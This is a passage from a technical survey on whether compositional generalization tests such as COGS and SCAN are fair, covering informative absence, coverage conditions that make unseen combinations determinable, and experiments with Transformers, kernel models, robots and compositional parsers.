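The original test could not separate the first rule from the third. When Wilson and Frank added strings that could, 79 of 100 Transformers followed the rule about the rarer letter without exception, and none followed the rule about the middle. When they trained 100 Transformers on strings of varied length, to make the training data a little more like language, all of them followed the rule about the rarer letter.

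A test like this can therefore show which rule a learner prefers among those that the test items separate. It can't show that the learner is unable to learn one of the others, since training never required any particular one, so "failure" is the wrong word for an unexpected result. The seven adults who never put the cracking modifier on a subject learned a rule that fitted everything they had seen. A learner can be said to fail only relative to a further aim, such as modelling how people learn, and then the fault lies in its bias and not in its use of the data.

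The subject-modifier task in COGS is poorly suited to this purpose. In Kim and Smolensky's experiment, someone who follows the narrow rule leaves the modifier out, so each rule predicts a recognisable answer. In COGS, the narrow rule excludes the test sentence, so it doesn't predict any particular logical form. A score of 0% could come from a network that follows the narrow rule, one that has learned the general rule but can't produce the output, or one that has learned something else.

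### When absence is evidence

Whether a learner should generalise across a gap also depends on why the gap is there. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of "She explained him the story". A learner who never hears "explain" used this way might conclude that English doesn't allow it. But the form might also be missing because people seldom talk about explaining things to someone, or because they usually choose "She explained the story to him".

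Zhao accordingly separates three things: whether the language permits an expression, how often there is an occasion to express its meaning (*q*), and how often speakers who have such an occasion choose that expression (*r*). If the expression is permitted, the probability of hearing it at any one time is θ = *qr*. The probability of not hearing it *n* times in a row is then

(1 − θ)ⁿ

If the language forbids the expression, the learner will never hear it. Its absence is therefore strong evidence of a restriction only when (1 − θ)ⁿ, the probability of never hearing it if it is allowed, is small. This requires that the learner had reason to expect the expression fairly often.

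The figure of 1 in 200,000 for a run of 100 object modifiers relied on such an expectation, since it took the rate of 13 in 113 as known. A learner who considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely has to average over them, and the probability becomes

1/(*n* + 1) = 1/101

This still favours the narrow rule, but about 2,000 times less strongly. If a hundred other kinds of noun phrase had occurred in both positions, the odds between the two rules would now be about even. So the case against the subject-modifier task depends heavily on what the learner expects, which the training data don't determine.

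Zhao shows that it also matters whether the absences come from one speaker or many. Suppose speakers use a permitted expression on 20% of possible occasions on average, but each speaker has their own rate. The probability that a learner fails to hear it on 16 such occasions is about 23% if they all come from one speaker, who may simply dislike the expression, and about 3% if they come from 16 different speakers. A benchmark like COGS, in which a single artificial grammar generates all the sentences, is arguably closer to the case of one speaker.

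Evidence about related expressions can make a learner more likely to accept a missing expression or more likely to reject it. In another of Zhao's calculations, a learner starts out 80% confident that an expression is permitted and then fails to hear it 16 times. If none of 12 earlier observations included related expressions, confidence falls only to about 70%. If six of the 12 did, it falls to 4%, because the learner had come to expect the missing expression too. The constructions that Moisio and colleagues added to COGS likewise make the general rule more plausible but the absence of the held-out combinations more noticeable.

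These calculations are for an ideal learner. Zhao proposes experiments to test whether people respond in the same way to the number of settings or to related expressions, but studies already show that people treat some absences as evidence and ignore others.

Perek and Goldberg (2015) describe an experiment by Wonnacott and colleagues in which adults learned an artificial language. When most verbs in the language appeared in only one construction, the learners avoided using verbs in a different one. They had noticed that the language had many restrictions.

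Zhao reanalysed five experiments by Samara and colleagues, who taught artificial languages to adults and children. Some familiar words appeared in only one of two constructions, and learners rated how acceptable these words were in the other. All learners heard the same sentences equally often, but the two constructions meant the same thing for some learners and different things for others. Zhao measured how much lower learners rated the familiar words than completely new words in the same construction. On a five-point scale, this difference was on average 0.85 points larger when the constructions had the same meaning, so learners were more cautious when they kept hearing another way of saying the same thing.

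What people infer from examples also depends on how they think the examples were chosen. Zhao cites a study by Hsu and Griffiths in which adults avoided an unheard combination more when they met the examples as things a speaker had said than when they met the same examples in a classification exercise with feedback.

Kim and Smolensky's participants had almost no reason to be cautious. In the colour experiment, the modifier appeared whenever a shape was blue and never appeared on a subject, so the shape that did the hitting was never blue in training and a modified subject was never needed. The language also had no other way to express that shape's colour, and participants learned the language through an exercise with corrections. In Zhao's terms, *q* was zero, so the absence of modified subjects was no evidence about the grammar. The experiment shows that people generalise when a gap has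 an obvious explanation outside the language, but not what they would do with a long record of speech in which modified objects are common and modified subjects never occur, as in the COGS training set.

### How closely should a model match people?

If people are the standard, a perfect score may not be the right target. In the cracking experiment, successful learners put the modifier on the subject 68% of the time, and some never did. A model that always did so would be more consistent than the people used to justify the test. A model of human learning is better compared with the whole range of human answers, so the designer needs to collect answers from people given the same training examples.

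Kim and Linzen's benchmark doesn't always follow the human standard. In one test, models are trained on clauses nested up to two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and then tested on 3 to 12 levels. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people can understand between three and five levels, and that deeper nesting rarely occurs in texts. They still count a model's failure at 12 levels as a flaw, because English grammar sets no limit and the models don't share human limits on memory. The standard for that test is the grammar that linguists attribute to English speakers, whether or not any speaker could pass.

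## Mathematical conditions under which seen combinations determine unseen ones

The human standard requires a new experiment for each new kind of test. On the mathematical view, a held-out test is fair if its designer can prove that the right answers follow from the training data and a stated assumption about how parts combine.

### Three shapes and three colours

Suppose a shop sells badges in three shapes and three colours. Each badge's price is an amount for its shape plus an amount for its colour. A learner knows this rule but not the amounts, and sees five of the nine prices.

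| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 6 | ? |
| Square | ? | 9 | 11 |
| Triangle | ? | ? | 15 |

These five prices determine the other four. The two circles show that blue costs 3 more than red, so the red square costs 6. The two squares show that green costs 2 more than blue, so the green circle costs 8 and the blue triangle costs 13, which means the red triangle costs 10. The learner can't work out the separate amounts for each shape and colour, because raising every shape by 1 and lowering every colour by 1 would leave all the prices unchanged.

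Now suppose the learner sees only the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle. Every shape and every colour appears, so the training set has marginal coverage. But no two of these badges share a shape or colour. The blue square costs 9, and its shape might account for 5 of that or for 1. The data fit both equally well, so the learner cannot determine the prices of the other six badges.

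We can see the difference by drawing a point for each shape and each colour, and a line joining the shape and colour of each badge the learner has seen. The five badges in the table form a single chain: red, circle, blue, square, green, triangle. The data determine an unseen badge's price exactly when a path joins its shape to its colour, and you can find that price by alternately adding and subtracting the prices along the path. For the red triangle, that gives 15 − 11 + 9 − 6 + 3 = 10.

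If one factor has *d*₁ values and the other has *d*₂, it takes at least *d*₁ + *d*₂ − 1 lines to connect all the points. Determining the whole grid therefore takes at least that many combinations, and together they must link all the values. A learner who sees red and blue circles, red and blue squares, and a green triangle has seen five badges and every colour and shape, but can't determine the other four prices because none of the badges seen links green or the triangle to the other values.

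In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) prove that, for two factors, a linked group of combinations determines every combination of the values it contains, and no others. With 100 values for each factor, 199 combinations can therefore be enough to determine all 10,000.

### How the assumption changes the count

With more factors, the number of combinations needed depends heavily on what the learner may assume. The table shows this for three factors with four values each, which can combine in 64 ways.

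| Smallest training set | What it contains | Assumption under which it fixes all 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every value (marginal coverage) | The output shows the contribution of each value separately |
| 10 | Enough to compare all the values of each factor | The output is a single total of three contributions, one per factor |
| 16 | Every pair of values (pairwise coverage) | Each part of the output depends on at most two factors, and the output shows each part separately |
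| 37 | Enough to compare all the pairs too | The output is a single total of contributions from pairs of values |
| 64 | Every combination | None |

Four combinations are enough for a task like word-for-word translation, if the learner knows which output word corresponds to which input word.

With three factors of four values each, there are 12 unknown contributions. If the learner sees only their total for each combination, two of the 12 are redundant, because shifting a constant from one factor to another leaves the total unchanged, so 10 remain to be determined. One way to choose the training set is to take a starting combination and change one factor at a time, which gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 combinations. For *m* factors with *d* values each, this takes *m*(*d* − 1) + 1 combinations.

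Pairwise coverage takes at least 16 combinations because the first two factors have 16 pairs of values and each combination contains only one of them. Sixteen are enough if we number the values of each factor from 0 to 3 and set the third value to the remainder when the sum of the other two is divided by 4.

Seeing every pair is not enough to determine a single total, even when only pairs matter. In the set of 16 just described, the first two values always determine the third. An effect of the third factor therefore looks exactly like a joint effect of the first two, and these two explanations give different totals for combinations outside the set. Determining any total made up of pair contributions takes at least 37 combinations: one for a starting total, nine for the effects of single values and 27 for the effects of pairs.

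Designers often choose the training combinations at random, which takes more combinations than choosing them carefully. Mahajan and colleagues prove that about 2*cd*(*m* + 1 + ln *d*) random draws determine an additive function with probability at least 1 − 1/*c*. For ten factors with ten values each, about 2,700 random draws give at least a 90% chance of determining the function on all 10 billion combinations, while 91 carefully chosen combinations would be enough. The formula doesn't help with small problems, since for the three factors in the table it gives over 400 draws when there are only 64 combinations.

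### When one part can hide another

Most outputs are more complicated than a sum. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) consider a program that draws two small figures, called sprites, and lays one over the other. They write the output as

*f*(*z*) = *C*(φ₁(*z*₁), …, φ_K(*z*_K))

where *z*_k describes the *k*th component, φ_k draws it, and *C* combines the drawings into one picture. The learner knows *C* and has to learn the drawing functions.

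Wiedemer and colleagues first require compositional support, which means that training contains every value of each component that the test uses. This extends marginal coverage to continuous values such as positions. Compositional support is not enough when one sprite can hide the other. If the two sprites always have similar positions in training, the front one always covers part of the one behind, and no learner can know what the hidden part looks like. They therefore also require sufficient support, which means that training shows each value of a component with enough different partners to reveal the whole component. In the sprite example, every pixel of the rear sprite must be visible at least once.

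Under these two conditions, a model that matches the true outputs on the training data provably matches them on every new combination too. The proof assumes that all the functions are smooth, that the model uses the true *C*, and that it already draws the components correctly for one starting combination. Training must also include small variations around each combination. Because these variations show one sprite moving slightly while the other stays still, pictures in which the sprites always have similar positions could be enough if the drawings simply added up, even though three unlinked badges are not.

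In one experiment, they trained two networks on pictures in which one sprite always had a standard form while the other varied. They scored each network on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average picture. Over all combinations, the network with *C* built in scored 0.951 and the ordinary network scored −0.500. On pictures like those in training, they scored almost the same, at 0.957 and 0.948. The training data were enough only for the first network because only that network had the theorem's assumption built in.

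### Modules that never meet

A learner may not be told which parts a task uses. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*. Their tasks come from a "teacher" network whose weights are a mixture of a few modules, each itself a set of weights. A "student" network receives the teacher's inputs and outputs for many tasks, but never the modules or the proportions in which each task mixes them.

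Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks mix 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module occurs in training, but a student that fits all these tasks perfectly can still fail on a task that mixes 1 with 6. The hidden units of a network have no fixed order, so the student may have stored modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the units in another. No training task uses modules from both groups, so the mismatch doesn't affect the training error. If the student must also fit tasks that mix 3 with 4, it has to use the same order for both groups, and it can then handle any mixture of the six.

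Schug and colleagues call this property connected support, and it serves the same purpose as the chain of badges. They prove that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will generalise to every mixture if training has both compositional and connected support, and give counterexamples where either is missing. Three random mixtures are enough for each pair of modules, so 15 tasks would be enough in this example. The student also needs examples of each new task to infer which mixture the task uses.

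The theorem assumes unlimited data for each task and a student with exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. Size matters because a student with more modules than training tasks could use one module per task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In simulations, a slightly oversized student learned best. But when each task switched modules on or off, the student recovered the modules noticeably less well once it had more than eight times as many hidden units or more than twice as many modules as the teacher. Schug and colleagues also note that they can't guarantee ordinary training will find the right solution, even when one exists.

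### Waterbirds on land

Mahajan and colleagues apply the additive idea to recognising pictures. Their main example uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land. Training contains three of the four combinations, and waterbirds on land are missing. The researchers assume that each attribute contributes a quantity called an energy, and that the energies add up. The probability of a picture *x* with attributes *z* is

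*p*(*x* | *z*) = exp(−Σ *E*ᵢ(*x*, *z*ᵢ)) / *Z*(*z*)

where *E*ᵢ is the energy from the *i*th attribute and *Z*(*z*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. You can find the energy for a waterbird on land by adding those for a waterbird on water and a landbird on land, then subtracting the one for a landbird on water. This is the same calculation as for the badges, although the pictures themselves do not add up in any simple way.

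The method based on this theorem needs labels for both attributes and an estimate of how common each combination will be in the test. Mahajan and colleagues tested it on several real datasets by removing one combination at a time from the training data and recording accuracy on whichever combination each method handled worst. On the bird photographs, their method averaged 78.7% and ordinary training averaged 43.0%. When training included all four combinations, their method scored 86.0% and ordinary training scored 62.3%. Removing a combination therefore lowered ordinary training's score by 19 points, even though the other three combinations provided enough information to handle the missing one if the assumption is right.

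The photographs alone are weak evidence for the assumption, since an existing method for correcting unbalanced data scored 77.3%. The new method's advantage was much clearer on celebrity portraits that vary in hair colour and gender, where it scored 81.8% and the best of the others scored 67.8%.

### A task that addition can't solve

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) ask what a learner can do without a built-in rule for combining parts. They study kernel models, which predict an answer from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. These models closely approximate neural networks under certain conditions, such as when the networks have very wide layers. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

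They prove that such a model can only add up values, one for each part and each combination of parts that it met in training. For inputs with two parts, its output on a training example is

*f*(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The last term lets the model fit any training data by memorising it. The model has no value for that term when a pair is new, so its prediction is the sum of the first two terms.

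This makes some simple reasoning impossible. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must say whether two items belong together. Training shows that A goes with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F, but that B does not go with E. Anyone who knows that belonging together is transitive can work out that A goes with C and D with F, but that A does not go with F, nor D with C. A model that adds would need positive totals for the two matching pairs and negative totals for the other two:

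- *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(C) and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(F) must be positive
- *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(F) and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(C) must be negative

Both lines contain the same four terms, so they have the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative. More training of the same kind would not help.

A kernel model can, however, put items in order, which looks like a similar task. If each item has a rank, the model can subtract the second item's rank from the first's, and the sign of the result shows which item ranks higher.

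When inputs have three parts, the model can also use pairs of parts that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a task in which a context determines which of two features gives the answer. The model can solve this task for a new pair of features if each feature appeared in each context during training, because it can learn a value for each combination of context and feature.

Even then, biases in the training data can make the model fail. It may partly memorise the training examples even though it has also found the right rule, or it may rely on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training. In experiments, several standard image networks behaved as the theory predicts on tasks that addition can solve. The proof does not cover networks whose internal representations change enough during training, so the impossibility result does not apply to neural networks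 in general.

In the grouping task, the data and the transitivity rule together determine every answer, so the test is fair to a learner that is allowed to assume transitivity. Failure would show that a model lacks this assumption or can't use it.

### When every step is visible

The proofs need far less data when the learner can see each step. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks of *T* steps in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. Each step uses one of *D* operations, which gives *D*^T possible tasks, and training shows the output of every step. They prove that

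*D* ln(100*DT*)

random training tasks are enough for a suitable learner to identify the operations in a new task with at most a 2% chance of error. With ten operations and five steps, that is about 85 tasks out of 100,000.

The number comes from bounding the chance that random tasks fail to show every operation at every step. The chance that *n* random tasks never use a particular operation at a particular step is (1 − 1/*D*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*n*/*D*). There are *DT* pairs of operation and step, so the chance of missing at least one is at most *DT*e^(−*n*/*D*). This bound falls to 1% when *n* reaches *D* ln(100*DT*). The random tasks only have to provide this marginal coverage, which ten carefully chosen tasks would also provide.

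The theorem also requires unlimited examples of each training task and several examples of the new one. More important for the disputes about fairness, it assumes that any two operations the learner considers possible at a step give observably different results, whatever operations came before. The two rules for "twice" in SCAN, with and without an exception for "jump", give identical results after "walk". The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a learner that considers both rules possible will interpret "jump twice" correctly.

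Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the effect of showing intermediate steps, using strings of ten bits. Each task had two secret positions, and the answer was whether the bits there differed. They kept some of the 45 possible tasks out of training. A Transformer trained only on final answers did little better than chance on these missing tasks, however many others it had trained on. When the examples also gave the value of the first secret bit, accuracy became almost perfect as the number of training tasks grew.

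They also found that a badly chosen training set can fail even if it contains nearly all the tasks. This could happen if the set leaves out every task that uses a particular operation at a particular step. If there are 100 operations, that removes only 1% of the tasks, but the learner never sees that operation at that step.

### When the middle step is hidden

In many tests, the learner sees only the final answer and knows nothing about the functions involved. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) work out what is still possible in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their simplest task takes three symbols and has two steps:

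*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

Both functions are random tables, so there is no pattern in them to exploit. But a learner can notice when two fragments behave alike. Suppose training contains these examples:

`A B P → 7`
`C D P → 7`
`A B Q → 3`

"A B" and "C D" gave the same answer when followed by P, which suggests that they lead to the same hidden result. If so, the answer to "C D Q" is 3, even though "C D Q" never occurred in training.

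One match could be a coincidence, because with 50 symbols, two fragments with different hidden results agree in about one context in 50. Chang and colleagues therefore count fragments as interchangeable only if they produced the same output in at least *k* shared contexts and never produced different ones. The *k*-coverage of a training set is every input reachable from a training example by swapping interchangeable fragments. A higher *k* requires stronger evidence, so the coverage shrinks.

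They trained Transformers from scratch on this task with 50 symbols. Training used 70% of the inputs of each table, which allows about 61,000 full combinations. With 5,000 random examples, every unseen test item built from those table entries was already within coverage at *k* = 1, but the networks needed about 20,000 examples to succeed completely. After training on 10,000, they did much better on items with many supporting contexts than on items with few. On items outside coverage, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2%. The baseline learner of Geiger and colleagues, which also sees the hidden result, would need at most 3,500 well-chosen examples, because each table has 1,750 usable inputs.

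Chang and colleagues prove that with *n* symbols, the number of random examples needed grows roughly as *n*^c, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* increases. Experiments gave an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required almost five times as much data. The exponent hardly changed between networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For a task with three steps it was 2.58, so each doubling required six times as much data. It fell to 1.76 when the networks also learned to write out the intermediate results.

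This kind of learning fails almost completely on some tasks. If *x*₂ affects the second step directly as well as through the first, two fragments with the same hidden result may still lead to different answers. The learner can treat them as interchangeable only if they also have the same *x*₂, so it has far less evidence. On such a task, networks trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations did not generalise fully unless training went on for an extremely long time. Writing out the intermediate results helped but did not solve the problem.

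### Sixteen robot tasks out of 64

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets like these on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons. This gives the same 64 combinations as the table of counts.

| Training tasks | Coverage | Success on unseen tasks |
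|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every value once | 0.4% |
| 16 | Every pair once | 78.2% |
| 64 | Every combination | None unseen (78.6% over all tasks) |

The researchers kept the total number of demonstrations the same when they varied the number of training tasks, so the robot trained on 16 tasks saw more demonstrations of each. When demonstrations were scarce, it did better than the robot trained on all 64.

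In principle, four tasks could have been enough. A demonstration shows each stage separately, so a learner that knew each part of the instruction controls one stage would have had all the information it needed. But in the set of four, the first object always went with the first container and the first button. The robot could complete every training task by using just one part of the instruction, and it couldn't learn from training which part to follow when they disagreed. Wang and colleagues also built in the assumption that each part controls one stage, by giving a robot only the part of the instruction for the current stage. That robot did well on new combinations even after training on few tasks.

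Training on the 16 tasks could have succeeded because of their number rather than the pairs they cover. Wang and colleagues addressed this by comparing test tasks within training sets of the same size. Each test task contains three pairs, and success was generally higher when more of these had occurred in training, especially in sets of 12 tasks or fewer, which is good evidence that pairs matter. One likely reason is that the arm has to move from one place to the next, so a new pair of container and button requires a movement it has never practised.

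The researchers also prove an upper limit on how much worse a policy can do on the full set of tasks than on its training tasks. The limit depends on how much the mix of instructions differs between the two, but it is too loose to explain this result. The 16 training tasks show each object with only four of the 16 possible pairs of container and button. If all tasks are equally common, the limit on the rise in average error is therefore at least 1.5 times the largest possible error, which is more than the average could ever rise. For the set of four tasks, the figure is 1.875, which is also uninformative. The case for pairwise coverage here is therefore experimental.

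Wang and colleagues also gave the robot trained on four tasks a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on the 60 tasks missing from the original training rose from 0.4% to 54.7%, far above that of a robot trained only on those 64 demonstrations. They conclude that it had already learned the movements but not how to choose between them. That seems right, but the 54.7% doesn't measure success on unseen combinations, because the robot had by then seen each one once.

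In another task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the container for the second. To place the first object correctly, the robot had to take account of a later part of the instruction. The researchers always trained it on 12 tasks but varied how many pairs of first object and second container these included. With more pairs, the robot succeeded more often and put both objects in the same container less often. A robot that received only the current part of the instruction could not learn to avoid this mistake, because it lacked the necessary information. The assumption that had made four tasks enough did not hold for this task.

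These results all come from a few simulated tasks with programmed demonstrations. With human demonstrations of a similar task, training on nine of 27 combinations gave 11.7% success on those nine and 13.0% on the other 18, and we can learn little about coverage from scores that low.

### What if nobody knows the rule?

The main objection to this approach is that the rule of combination is seldom known for real benchmarks. Wiedemer and colleagues assume that the learner has the exact function that combines the parts, and nobody has such a function for English. If the assumed rule is even slightly wrong, the answer that the data provably determine may be wrong too. The theorems also mostly describe a learner that has the right structure and fits its training data perfectly, whereas a benchmark designer wants to know what to expect from an ordinary network.

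The designers of artificial benchmarks like SCAN and COGS know the rule exactly, but this is only a partial answer. The theorems apply only if the learner also has the assumption, and a network trained from scratch doesn't start with the designers' knowledge.

The proofs are useful even when nobody can be sure the assumption holds, because they show exactly what a test designer is asking a learner to assume. Several of the disputed tests, like the bird photographs, include three of four combinations in training and hold out the fourth.

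| Test | In training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | "walk", "walk twice", "jump" | "jump twice" |
| Proper names | "Emma" alone, "Emma" as subject, "Paula" alone | "Paula" as subject |
| Subject modifiers | simple object, simple subject, object with a modifier | subject with a modifier |
| Adjectives | "is sleepy", "the sleepy cat", "is asleep" | "the asleep cat" |

If the two factors combine independently, the three corners determine the fourth in every row, though for "asleep" they give the wrong result. The same assumption would therefore make both the proper-name task and the subject-modifier task fair. Without it, three corners are not enough for either task. Any reason to accept one task and reject the other must come from further evidence, such as the long run of object modifiers.

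Designers who don't want to assume a rule can still measure *k*-coverage. Chang and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes it from only the examples and their answers, for any task with inputs of a fixed length. A designer could use the algorithm to find test items that a learner can solve by swapping fragments that behaved alike in training. But an item outside coverage may still be fair, since a learner may reach the answer in other ways, such as by knowing that the order of two inputs doesn't matter or that the same operation occurs at two different steps. "Jump twice" would fall outside coverage however many other verbs the training data contained, because "jump" and "walk" never give the same output and so could never count as interchangeable by this definition.

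## Is full coverage necessary, or only enough?

Geiger and colleagues' standard faces the same objection as *k*-coverage, since a learner may have some other way to reach an answer that the training data don't cover. Their paper can be read either way on whether full local coverage is necessary for fairness. They title their definition of it "A Property Sufficient for Fairness", which allows for fair training sets without it. But they also say that some earlier tests "fail to meet this minimal requirement", and that a training set for the eight logic sentences is fair "if and only if" it includes all the inputs to both functions.

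Moisio and colleagues agree that full coverage is enough for a fair test but deny that it is necessary, because requiring it would rule out structural tests. This argument won't persuade anyone who already thinks those tests are unfair.

Whether full coverage is necessary depends on the learner. In the 2019 paper, "fair" means that the baseline learner learns the whole function, and that learner can't answer any input that needs a row missing from its tables. Full coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the baseline learner. This doesn't show that full coverage is necessary for a learner that can fill in a missing row another way.

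### Negation without one of its rows

A small change to the logic example shows the difference. Suppose we replace F ⇒ ¬T with F ⇒ εF in the fair training set. The four training sentences are then T ⇒ εF, T ⇒ ¬F, F ⇒ εF and F ⇒ εT. The arrow still receives all four pairs of truth values and ε still receives both T and F, but ¬ now receives only F.

Suppose a second learner works like the baseline learner but also assumes that each operator is one-to-one, so different inputs give different outputs. The learner sees in training that ¬ turns F into T, so it can infer that ¬ turns T into F, the only other value.

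| Held-out sentence | Baseline learner | Learner that assumes one-to-one operators |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | no answer | T |
| T ⇒ ¬T | no answer | F |

The second learner gets all four right. It doesn't need its extra assumption for F ⇒ ¬T, because training shows that the arrow gives T whenever its left side is F, whatever is on the right. The baseline learner fails on that sentence only because it can't continue without a value for ¬T. But the answer to T ⇒ ¬T does depend on the missing row.

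The assumption could have been wrong, since an operator that always returns T would also fit the four training sentences.

There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight sentences for training. Only 4 of them give full coverage, but 14 determine every answer for a learner that assumes one-to-one operators.

### Why every standard needs an assumption

Even full coverage leaves room for such guesswork. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why green emeralds are evidence that all emeralds are green. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue if not. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules give different colours for emeralds first examined later.

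The same construction works on the original, fair training set. An operator could reverse its input everywhere except in T ⇒ ¬T, where it leaves the second T unchanged. Although contrived, this operator agrees with ordinary negation on all four training sentences and all their intermediate labels, so the data don't exclude it.

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar argument about learning programs. Suppose a learner treats every possible way of answering as a candidate. Whatever it has seen, half of the candidates that fit its training data will answer yes to a new yes-or-no question and half will answer no, so it has no basis for choosing. With eight sentences, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign truth values. Four training answers leave 16 of these, and for each held-out sentence, eight of the 16 give T and eight give F.

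The next table shows how many of these 16 remain under stronger assumptions. The second row assumes that the inner step passes one of two values to the arrow.

| What the learner assumes and sees | Fair set | Changed set |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, final answers only | 16 | 16 |
| The tree, final answers only | 6 | 6 |
| The tree, with intermediate labels | 1 | 2 |
| The tree and one-to-one operators, with intermediate labels | 1 | 1 |

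Even the fair set determines the answers only for a learner that makes assumptions.

### What the 2019 standard assumes

The biggest assumption is the tree, which the designer gives to the learner. Any function has a trivial tree in which the root takes the whole input in a single step. With that tree, full coverage would require training on every possible example, leaving nothing to test. The four logic sentences are enough only with the two-step tree.

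The choice of tree also affects which COGS tests count as fair. Taken literally, the standard makes the proper-name task unfair, but Moisio and colleagues read it more loosely. Because all simple noun phrases have logical forms of the same shape, they think the standard allows a new noun phrase in a familiar role and excludes only new structures. In effect, they assume a tree in which the sentence-building step receives only the shape of the noun phrase, not the particular noun.

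The standard also assumes intermediate labels, which COGS doesn't provide. Finally, it assumes that each local function depends only on the values it receives from its children. This assumption rules out the operator with an exception for T ⇒ ¬T.

Satisfying this last assumption takes some care in English. In "Emma burned the cake", the subject did the burning, but in "The cake burned", the subject is what burned. A step that works out the subject's role therefore needs information about whether the verb has an object. A designer can include that information in the value that the verb phrase passes up the tree, but this creates more values and more rows to cover.

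Geiger and colleagues defend full coverage by saying that some functions would otherwise be "underdetermined". But even the covered functions are underdetermined unless the learner assumes that each function ignores its context. Requiring full coverage allows the learner that assumption and no further ones, and it isn't obvious why it should be acceptable when assuming that each operator is one-to-one is not.

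### How much of COGS a few assumptions cover

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, measured how many COGS test sentences are covered under such assumptions, without training a network. They give each word an address, the path of labels that leads to it in the logical form. In "Emma ate the cake on the table", the address of "cake" is "theme", and that of "table" is "theme, then on". A test sentence counts as covered if some training sentence has the same set of addresses and each word of the test sentence appears in training at the same address.

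They then counted again, treating certain addresses or words as equivalent. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it. The second column covers the proper-name task, three other tests with isolated words, and one with isolated verbs.

| Assumption | Isolated words (5 tests) | Subject modifiers | All 21 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Only the last label of an address matters | 0% | 60.4% | 34.4% |
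| Agents, themes and recipients are alike | 0% | 92.0% | 69.2% |
| Words of the same class are alike | 100% | 92.2% | 95.9% |

The proper-name task needs an assumption about words, and the subject-modifier task needs assumptions about positions.

The 92% probably makes the subject-modifier task look easier than it is. The addresses come from the logical forms, where "cake" is the theme both in "Emma ate the cake on the table" and in "The cake on the table burned". The method therefore doesn't capture that the modifier has moved to the left of the verb.

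Stronger assumptions always cover more. The assumptions in the table cover only 22% of the sentences with deeply nested prepositional phrases. Coverage rose to 98.5% when Maeda and colleagues also treated "in", "on" and "beside" as alike and merged the other positions into broad groups. But this left only two sentence patterns in the whole training set, and they warn that such coarse grouping could allow ungrammatical or meaningless combinations. It would help to count how many wrong combinations each assumption allows. For example, treating all adjectives as alike would allow "the asleep cat".

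### Parsers with composition built in

Some systems pass tests that their training data don't cover, because their designers built in assumptions like these. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the AM parser to COGS. For each sentence, the parser predicts a small piece of meaning for every word and a tree that links the pieces, and fixed rules then assemble them. One of these rules attaches a modifier to a noun, and it works the same way whether the noun is a subject or an object.

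The best version needed a lot of help to reach 78% on subject modifiers. It used word representations from BERT, which had already been trained on plenty of English with modified subjects, and its own training set contained extra examples of the isolated words. It also received the distance between words, without which it scored 49%. Weißenhorn and colleagues added the distances because a prepositional phrase in COGS always modifies the noun just before it, so this part of the design reflects knowledge of the benchmark.

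The built-in rules still seem to account for most of the success. Without BERT or the extra examples, the parser averaged 74.6% over the three structural tests in COGS, far above the ordinary networks. LeAR, another parser with built-in composition, scored 93% on subject modifiers with only the standard training set.

Giving a network the syntax tree without the rules isn't enough. Weißenhorn and colleagues also trained and tested BART, a pretrained Transformer, on correct syntax trees instead of plain sentences. Yao and Koller report that it still scored 0% on subject modifiers.

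Yao and Koller also report a failure that missing coverage doesn't easily explain. They changed the task so that the output was just each word's part of speech. A simple program that gives each word its most frequent tag from training scored 92% on sentences with modified subjects, while BART and T5 both scored 0%. For a learner that tags words one at a time, the training data cover nearly everything in the test. But for "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced 11 tags for nine words, with a verb in third place, as if the sentence had a modified object. T5 failed because it didn't treat the task as tagging each word separately.

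Built-in rules can also limit a system. On the structural tests in SLOG, the AM parser scored 70.8% overall, compared with 67.3% for Wei's system with learned rules and 40.6% for T5. But the AM parser scored 0% on relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where Wei's system scored 100%. Wei explains that the AM parser's rules have no operation for a clause that leaves out the indirect object.

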